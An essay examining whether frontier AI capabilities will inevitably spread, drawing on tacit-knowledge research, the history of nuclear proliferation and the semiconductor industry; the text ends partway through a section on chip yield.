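# Will frontier AI capability inevitably spread to many actors?

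## The claim and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring and is now far behind it. A handful of companies build frontier systems. Since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, governments and researchers have argued over whether anyone can or should stop others from catching up. The measures in dispute restrict chips, models, access to models, or the publication of methods. They are called nonproliferation controls, after the effort to keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons.

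One common reply is that such controls cannot work, because many others will soon be able to do whatever the leading laboratories can do today. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made this argument when governments were worried about Mythos and Fable, two models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that he expects other developers to match them within months, and open-source developers slightly later. A Google engineer made a similar case in 2023, in a leaked memo remembered for the words "no moat". Such predictions predate AI and have failed before. In the early 1960s, many officials expected far more states to have nuclear weapons than ever have.

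### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A demonstration shows that a thing can be done. Once one laboratory has a system with some ability, everyone else knows that the ability is within reach.
2. The cost of a fixed capability falls. A fixed capability is a level of performance held constant over time, such as what GPT-4 could do in March 2023.
3. Methods leak, or their inventors publish them.
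4. Someone releases the weights of a comparable model. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it.
5. So many actors will soon obtain the capability.
6. So restricting it is futile.

There is decent evidence that demonstrating a capability encourages others to pursue it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had. After a breakthrough at one laboratory, others pursued work they might otherwise have thought too risky. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories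 had their own within months.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, gives a simple example of falling costs. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips provided more computing per dollar and better algorithms needed less of it. Heim and Pilz's model of how capabilities spread explicitly assumes that every actor gets the same improvements in efficiency. Cheaper chips are on sale to anyone allowed to buy them, but a follower gets better algorithms only if somebody shares them or the follower works them out. Algorithms also account for the larger share of the saving. By Heim and Pilz's figures, the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the amount needed for 93% accuracy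 on ImageNet halved every nine months. Followers would therefore get most of the saving in this example only if the better algorithms reached them.

Epoch AI lists three channels through which methods spread: researchers gossip, they change employers, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. But the AI engineer and podcaster Shawn Wang complained, in ChinaTalk's *What It Takes to Compete in AI*, that outsiders know less and less about the big laboratories' work and never learned even the size of GPT-4. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers the case in which the leading groups neither publish nor leak. Everyone else would then know only what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". That is a guess, but it is a modest lead for a proposal in favour of secrecy to predict.

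If a developer releases the weights of a capable model, the other premises become unnecessary, because nobody who wants to use the model needs to have understood the demonstration, found the money or learned the method. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026); in July 2025, five of the ten most popular were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Heim and Pilz point out that release is also permanent. Theft would have the same effect, and *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that a thief could copy stolen weights across the internet, which is impossible with older dangerous technology such as a centrifuge. But the premise that someone will release the weights is a prediction about what companies will choose to do. Epoch AI notes that Meta argued loudly for open models in 2024 and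 later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu went the other way.

The last step, from "many will obtain it" to "restriction is futile", is a separate claim that the first five lines don't support on their own. A capability spreads whether it reaches everyone in five weeks or in fifteen years. The conclusion that restriction is futile also requires either that no restriction can delay the spread, or that the drawbacks of restriction outweigh the benefits of the extra time. Either may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

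People who agree that capabilities will spread disagree about how to respond. Heim and Pilz expect a short window before poorer groups reproduce a new capability, and they conclude that it may be rational for governments to "buy time", for example by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute (the chips and computing work that training requires). Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, rejects that approach as unrealistic and too authoritarian, but she wants societies to use the delay to prepare. She calls this delay the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, an advocacy piece from the International Center for Law & Economics, goes further, arguing that the main task is increasingly to harden deployed systems against misuse, with less emphasis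 on keeping adversaries from compute.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes "less feasible" as the number of developers grows. This is a weaker claim than that control is futile, since it leaves room for controls that work on some actors for some time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* stresses that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were "at least somewhat enforceable" only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Whether AI has a similar bottleneck depends on which part of AI one means to control.

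### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start with compute, meaning many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and enormous quantities of data, mostly text and computer code. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later predictions. The program repeats this a vast number of times. The resulting model can plausibly continue any text but is awkward to use. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and act as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. In this stage, the model learns partly by imitating examples and partly by trial and error, with a program scoring its attempts.

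Training produces weights, which can be stored in a set of files. A person who uses a chatbot through a website never receives those files, because the company runs the model and sends back the answers.

Staff are harder to list as an input. They choose the model's design and data mixture, decide which of hundreds of possible changes to try, and notice when a long training run is going wrong. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments rather than the final training run, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets. The finished weights reflect the experiments that worked, but they don't record which ones failed or why the staff gave up on them.

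### Three things that can spread

"AI capability" in the argument can mean a finished model, the method for making one, or the ability to advance the frontier. People often cite evidence about one of these as if it were evidence about another.

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, shows the difference. Meta published the model's weights but, as the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* notes, not all of its code or training data. Anyone with suitable chips could run and adapt the model the same day, and so benefit from what Meta had spent on it. But they could not repeat Meta's training run, and the release did not give them the chips or staff to build a better model. Llama 3 spread widely without increasing the number of organisations able to advance the frontier.

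Training a model also costs far more than running one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, probably cost millions of dollars, while *Artificial Influence* put the cost of running an open model of the same size on rented chips at under $20 an hour. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concludes that many more actors can afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one. The spread of finished models is therefore what matters to anyone worried about misuse by criminals or terrorists, and the inevitability argument is strongest for that kind of spread. Someone worried about which country will lead in AI in ten years should care much more about the ability to develop more advanced models.

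A recipe falls between these. It spreads fully only when it has become a codified method, written down well enough for a competent stranger to use. The academics who nearly rebuilt AlphaFold 2 had most of a recipe but no finished model from DeepMind to copy.

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Heim and Pilz distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance requires less and less investment, from a performance effect, in which a given investment buys more and more performance. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a dangerous capability first, and by the time a smaller company reaches it, the large investor has a more dangerous one. Each capability can therefore spread widely while the same few firms stay ahead on newer ones. Access to a finished model does give developers some help in catching up, because they can train a weaker model on a stronger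 one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold without closing it.

### Tacit knowledge

If methods always spread as easily as weights do, only money and chips would hold followers back. The main reason to doubt that they do is tacit knowledge, an idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but have not written down, or cannot, and it passes mainly through practice and contact. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. In an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi wrote that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance.

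The sociologist Harry Collins showed what this does to a new technology in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed a laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and kept secret until 1970. The TEA laser produced its beam in gas at atmospheric pressure, which other experts had told its inventors was impossible. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later the North American scientists from whom the technique had come.

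Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had brought in someone from one. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved a person moving for a long stay. Two attempts relied on an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both failed.

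Some of this was plain secrecy. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove you have done the thing but never enough to let anyone else do it. But openness would not have been enough, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know what made the lasers work. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that machinists must follow them very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought a conversation between the British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

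Collins warned that he had picked an untypical case, a new experimental field that suited his thesis, and that he could not rule out somebody building the laser from publications or reinventing it. A British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. By the time he published, two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and a journal had printed instructions detailed enough to include manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that set out to follow them began by telephoning the authors. He documented a delay of months or a few years among groups that could telephone each other. The delay can be longer when groups have less contact. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, which Western scientists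 managed to repeat only in 1999, about twenty years later. He attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Collins later decided that he had been treating different kinds of tacit knowledge as one, and *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides it into three. People could describe relational tacit knowledge if they took the trouble, but they keep it secret or don't realize that the listener needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living among the people who have it, as with a sense of what counts as a proper move in a martial art. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* argues that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that no one can foresee how to do so for the collective kind. Collins adds that a lot of what the laser builders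 knew was relational. Other scholars doubt that the collective kind exists as he describes it. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that his evidence shows only people interacting with one another, not knowledge held by a group as a whole.

Bodily skill should matter little in training a model, which is done at a keyboard, although it may matter a great deal in the factories that make the chips. Relational knowledge probably matters most. It includes knowing which settings are critical and which are incidental, which published tricks fail at large scale, and what a warning sign looks like in the first week of a run. Collective knowledge would cover what researchers call taste, the shared sense of which ideas deserve expensive experiments. The mixture of these kinds of knowledge affects how long followers must wait. Relational knowledge can spread piece by piece, through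 a talkative colleague or a careful technical report, so a barrier made mostly of it would be leaky. Taste would spread only when people move, and perhaps only when several move together.

### The opposing view

People who doubt that the frontier will spread rest much of their case on skill of this sort. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) says that even inside large organisations only a limited number of experts can develop cutting-edge models, and that companies share less than they used to. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe an insular ecosystem in which the same small, closely connected group of people develops today's leading models at one company after another. On this view, the leaders will remain few because only a few hundred or a few thousand people have the skill, and they work in a few places.

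Unwritten know-how can spread when researchers change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on research that treats hiring engineers as a central way for firms to gain their rivals' unwritten know-how. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that a non-disclosure agreement may protect a specific secret but does not stop researchers from taking their general expertise to a new employer. However, this movement helps whoever can hire, which is usually the richest firm. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Researchers also move towards the firms with more compute as well as away from them. A small group that cannot offer chips or competitive salaries gains almost no know-how this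 way.

A rival explanation for why there are few leaders is that they own the most chips. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The two explanations are hard to separate, since experiments need chips and good researchers go where the experiments are. A follower's lag is the time it takes to reach a fixed capability after the first system has done so. The lag combines the effects of everything the follower is short of, and the know-how barrier is only the part caused by missing tacit knowledge. The informative cases are followers that lagged despite having plenty of chips, money and data.

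## Nuclear weapons since 1945: why the predicted spread did not happen

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a dangerous capability that experts expected to spread widely and that did not. Several governments with money, good physicists and a strong motive tried to build a bomb after the United States had, some of them with detailed descriptions of the first American bombs. Their progress is evidence of how long a lack of skill can delay a determined government. But many other governments could have built a bomb and decided against it, and a lack of skill doesn't explain those cases.

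An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors, or uranium with an unusually high share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment, which raises this share, now usually relies on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes by weight. The simplest bomb design, the gun, fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. An implosion bomb surrounds its core with high explosive, which must detonate at almost the same moment on every side to squeeze the core until a chain reaction runs through it. Implosion is harder to achieve, but reactor-made plutonium does not work in a gun. The United States used a gun bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

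### What the forecasters expected

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and outside experts. The earliest mistake was to underestimate how soon the Soviet Union would build a bomb. In 1946 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have an atomic device between 1950 and 1953. The CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a report circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949.

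Later forecasts mostly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1957 US intelligence judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce nuclear weapons within a decade with their own resources. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private American research group, concluded that twelve countries could make two to four plutonium weapons in five years. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that year that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to build a bomb once it was physically able to.

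In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years. He thought many more might follow, because he expected the cost of making the weapons to fall by a factor of two to five. A month later, Kennedy warned at a press conference that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. People now make McNamara's argument about falling costs for AI models.

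Of the eight countries McNamara named, two got nuclear weapons within his ten years and two more did later. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel probably had one by about 1968. India tested in 1974, and South Africa had a weapon in 1979. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built one.

Later forecasts were no more cautious. Leonard Beaton, a British writer who was among the relative optimists in 1962, suggested in 1966 that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Its analysts thought the only realistic policy was to try to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa later built a bomb.

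Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it. Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil, Iraq and Libya started work towards a weapon and stopped at very different stages. Some accounts add Argentina and Switzerland, though it is debatable how serious either was.

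Yusuf finds that every country that got the bomb had been named as a candidate by at least one forecaster. He thinks the forecasters' main error was to treat technology as the driving force and neglect what governments wanted. McNamara did try to rate motives. He rated China's as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and those of the other countries on his list as low or unclear. China and Israel were the first two of these countries to get the bomb. He still missed India and South Africa, whose motives grew later. Kennedy's public version left motives out.

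American analysts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that were able but unwilling to build them, and for the same reason they underestimated how fast a poor country with determined leaders could move. They expected China's first device to use plutonium because they thought its uranium work lagged far behind. In 1963 the CIA estimated that China would have enriched uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969. China's first test, in 1964, used enriched uranium.

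Some of the forecasts can be read as conditional. The title of McNamara's memorandum refers to the diffusion of nuclear weapons "with and without a Test Ban Agreement", and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that summer. If alarming predictions helped produce treaties and security guarantees, some of those predictions failed because governments acted on them, though it is hard to say how much of the failure this explains. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials long shared a single view of the nuclear past and future, which limited the policies they could imagine. A shared expectation that nuclear weapons will spread may help governments prepare, but it also makes them slower to notice when the spread isn't happening.

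### What weapons designers could not write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that unwritten skill matters in making nuclear weapons. The basic science is public. The US government published an account of its wartime bomb project in 1945, and undergraduates have since drafted roughly feasible bomb designs from open sources. If this public knowledge were enough, anyone with fissile material could make a bomb without much trouble.

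The physicists who founded Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs, expected to need few people. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. No army or navy gun was fast and light enough for the bomb, so the laboratory had to design one. In 1944 its staff found that reactor-made plutonium would start its chain reaction too early in a gun, so they had to make implosion work, which meant learning to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles and to fire detonators at virtually the same instant.

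Weapons design had become more routine by the late 1980s, when MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers by then simulated explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. One interviewee estimated that the programs explained 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 percent of it. They said they made up for the programs' limits with judgment, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

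Newcomers learned by working alongside senior designers. A physicist with the right background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought there were about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

The designers had reasons to stress their own importance, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear testing, which would have threatened their occupation. They also worked on very compact hydrogen bombs, in which a small shortfall in the first explosion could stop the second from igniting. Cruder weapons tolerate much larger errors. So the interviews are good evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier of weapons design, but weaker evidence about getting a first bomb.

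### Building the same bomb again

The Soviet Union and Britain provide a more direct test because both began by trying to copy the Nagasaki bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave his handlers a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, and even with this information the Soviet team took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

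MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. Khariton said that even with the stolen description, his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The explosives and the firing system were especially difficult, and the project had to bring in experienced engineers to take charge of both. The stolen description mainly gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

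However, the Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry from scratch after a devastating war, and it could not test a plutonium bomb until it had produced enough plutonium. Much of its delay therefore had nothing to do with design skill. Four years is an upper limit on the delay caused by a lack of know-how, and the true figure could be much lower.

The British had more help. More than twenty of their scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they compiled a working manual from memory. Yet the British programme took five years from 1947. None of the former Los Alamos staff knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The team never found a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly as they set, and eventually filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. They also gave up on making an exact copy of the American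 bomb, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb on board, and redesigned the core twice. As in the Soviet case, other things slowed the work, including a shortage of fissile material and government departments that were reluctant to release skilled staff.

MacKenzie and Spinardi tabulate the approximate dates of each successful programme. Subtracting one date from the other gives the time that each country took.

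| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | about 11 (both dates uncertain) |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

Later programmes could draw on far more published science, but none was faster than the original. This may be because each country had to acquire the practical skill for itself. A simpler explanation is that later entrants were poorer, less hurried or keener on secrecy. We can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

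As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country's first nuclear test succeeded. They acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. If bomb design depended heavily on local, hard-won judgment, some newcomers should have failed on their first test.

The newcomer that did fail was Livermore, a second US weapons laboratory, which opened in California in 1952 with formal access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. It had no success until March 1955. Michael Aaron Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, uses Livermore to show how little documents can do for people who have never built a weapon. But Livermore had chosen not to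 copy Los Alamos and was trying an unusual uranium compound in its cores. Its failures show how hard it was to develop a new design without experience, but not that it would have failed to reproduce an existing one.

### Could the skill be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge, which exists only in people, might vanish. A later government could still make a bomb, but the work would be more like reinventing it than copying it. In this qualified sense, they say, nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) develops a similar idea, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and skills.

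The usual example of such a loss is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American warhead for submarine missiles. The Tennessee plant that made it stopped production at the end of the 1980s. When the government later decided to refurbish the warheads, most of the people who had made Fogbank had retired or left, and the records of the process were incomplete. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as best they could, but the product was not right. After a long investigation, they found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential and that modern cleaning methods had been removing it.

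The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so the trouble came only partly from lost skill, and keeping them on would not necessarily have prevented it. Like the laser builders whom Harry Collins studied, they had a working process without knowing why it worked. But after some years and a lot of money, the Americans did make Fogbank again.

### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory began a secret test of how far a country could get toward building a nuclear weapon with public information. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after officials' term for the next state to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified American documents, has compiled what the government has released about it.

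The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to design a "credible" weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use only open literature and unclassified help with computing. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from an experienced designer could have given them a clue.

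The physicists might have finished much sooner with a gun bomb. They chose plutonium implosion because it promised more efficient weapons and, they admitted, because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one by December 1966, after roughly three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory carried out a "hypothetical test" of it on paper. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, later told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

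This is good evidence that public information was enough for a workable design even in the 1960s, and it counts against the view that the essential secrets pass only from person to person. The participants thought they had an advantage over wartime Los Alamos because they knew a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The Soviet and British programmes also knew a bomb was possible but had much less published research to draw on.

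But the experiment stopped before anyone built anything, and building was where the Soviet and British teams had their worst problems. Dobson and Selden's report reportedly had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but no shop tried. A country would also need plutonium, and an appendix to the report estimates that producing 50 kilograms would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them.

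When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. He also thought that stolen blueprints alone would not give a country the understanding it needed. Design was probably not much of a barrier to a state with a few excellent physicists, but the experiment does not show how much of a barrier manufacture was.

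### Centrifuges after the 1970s

Producing the fissile material is the harder half of building a nuclear weapon. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, examines centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret British and American studies. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could stop. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect.

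In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview about the study, Kemp said that his team had spoken to the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He said that technology had once been a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary industrial tools became good enough to make centrifuges. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and several of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons.

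In Kemp's account, a state still needs to know how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. But this is a general skill that a country can get from its car makers or power industry, and it has little to do with the specialist knowledge of people who have built bombs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this. They accept that a new programme can draw useful tacit knowledge from civil nuclear power and other military work, and that a crude but workable bomb might be simpler than anything in their histories. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the work, says that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent. Their disagreement with Kemp is about dates, and both sides could be right. The barrier Kemp describes fell in the 1970s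 and 1980s, while the best evidence for the importance of bomb-specific skill comes from the 1940s and 1950s.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an example of how a barrier like this can weaken. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers have since built much of that skill into machines that laboratories now buy. Allison and Herzog think AI may do something similar for weapons work by guiding less experienced staff, though they note that other scholars expect states to struggle to adopt new technologies like this.

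### Libya and the Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge know-how from his former employer in Europe, sold nuclear equipment abroad through a network of middlemen. His most ambitious customer, Libya, bought centrifuges and parts, ordered many more, and received drawings for a warhead. In principle, these purchases let Libya avoid the problem that had delayed the Soviet Union and Britain for so long. In December 2003 it gave up the programme and let American, British and international inspectors remove the equipment. It was still far from having a bomb, and much of what it had bought had not been assembled.

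Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete system that Khan apparently promised. Colonel Gaddafi had a history of buying sophisticated Western weapons that his armed forces could not operate. Dennis argues that even if the whole factory had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to assemble a weapon. Kemp also blames conditions inside Libya, but he puts more weight on its institutions than on its lack of bomb-making know-how.

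Libya's experience is limited evidence of how much a country's engineers matter when it buys centrifuge technology. Deliveries were incomplete, partly because Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts at sea in 2003, and Libya stopped for political reasons before it was clear whether its engineers would have learned to use the technology. Still, Iran and North Korea, which had capable engineers, also received centrifuge technology from Khan, and both went on to run large numbers of the machines. His help did much more for them than for Libya, which lacked such engineers.

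Pakistan had even more help than Libya. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave it blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two in 1982. He believes that this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme, because its staff still had to learn how to build a bomb. Iran seems to have tried to buy experience directly, by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge does not stop a programme, but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

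### Why so few states have the bomb

The simplest rival explanation is that fissile material is scarce. The first American uranium plants were enormous, and after Hiroshima the United States would not have had enough uranium-235 for another such bomb until January 1946. Iraq had not made enough material for one weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Allison and Herzog point out that inspectors have long concentrated on fissile material because making it takes large and visible facilities, while the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. This bottleneck made the control system workable. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, the bottleneck has been weakening since the 1970s, yet there has been no rush of new nuclear states, so scarcity can't be the full explanation either.

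Alliances and treaties probably did more to restrain the richer countries. Yusuf attributes West European states' lack of nuclear ambition in 1960 to their trust in American protection under NATO. In the 1970s several commentators thought Japan was certain to build a bomb unless the United States renewed its security guarantee, but by the early 1980s experts considered this unlikely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections of their civil nuclear facilities. The treaty may have changed some governments' minds, but many that signed already had little wish for a bomb, so the number of signatories overstates its effect.

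Some people go further and say most governments never had much use for the weapon. Mueller, a political scientist, devotes a book chapter to the "limited appeal and value" of nuclear weapons, and credits efforts to control their spread with only "modest success". Kemp similarly thinks most capable states were content to know they could build a bomb if they had to. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because few governments or companies think they would be better off without capable AI.

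The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes the failures of states that wanted the bomb to poor management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) he compares programmes that began before about 1970 with those that began later. The early programmes succeeded fairly quickly, while most of the later ones failed and the few that succeeded took much longer, even though the technology was by then older and more widely available. Hymans argues that many of the later programmes belonged to rulers who ran their states as personal property, and that these rulers bullied or bypassed their scientists, chased quick results and destroyed the professional habits that a long technical project needs.

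Hymans's comparison of earlier and later programmes is hard to interpret because the dividing line falls at about the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Later programmes had to hide from inspectors and buy through middlemen, which would have slowed even a well-run one. Still, if the only barrier were technical, later programmes should have been faster as tools improved, and they were not. Poor management also makes the know-how barrier worse, because skilled people who leave or are afraid to report a failure don't pass on what they have learned.

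These causes apply to different countries. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb, had engineers at least as good as those of some countries that did. Their governments chose not to build one, often partly because of American protection. Lack of skill more plausibly explains some of the years that the Soviet Union and Britain spent on a bomb whose design they already had, and much of Libya's failure. It is hard to find a state that wanted the bomb badly and kept trying but was stopped for good by lack of know-how alone. Healey's rule that every country able to build the bomb would do so was wrong mainly because governments could choose not to.

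## Chip factories and jet engines: leads that lasted decades

Many governments that could have built nuclear weapons did not want them, which makes it hard to tell how much a lack of skill limited their spread. Advanced chips and aircraft engines are clearer cases, because nearly every industrial power would like to make its own. China is still behind in both, although it has spent heavily on them for decades and its engineers have had foreign chips and engines to take apart.

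### Yield

A chip factory builds layers of microscopic switches and wiring on a silicon disc called a wafer, in roughly a thousand steps over about three months. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced line can ruin a chip at any step. If each of a thousand steps went right 99.9% of the time, the share of chips that work, called the yield, would be only about 37%.

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a chip has an area of A square centimetres, the average chip has A × D defects. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, gives the chance that a chip has none:

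Y = exp(−A·D)

The largest AI chips have an area of about 8 cm². With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield Y is exp(−0.8), so about 45% of the chips work. With 0.5 defects, Y is exp(−4), or about 2%. Around sixty chips of this size fit on a standard wafer, so the factory with fewer defects gets about 27 good chips from each wafer and the other gets about one, though they spend almost the same amount.

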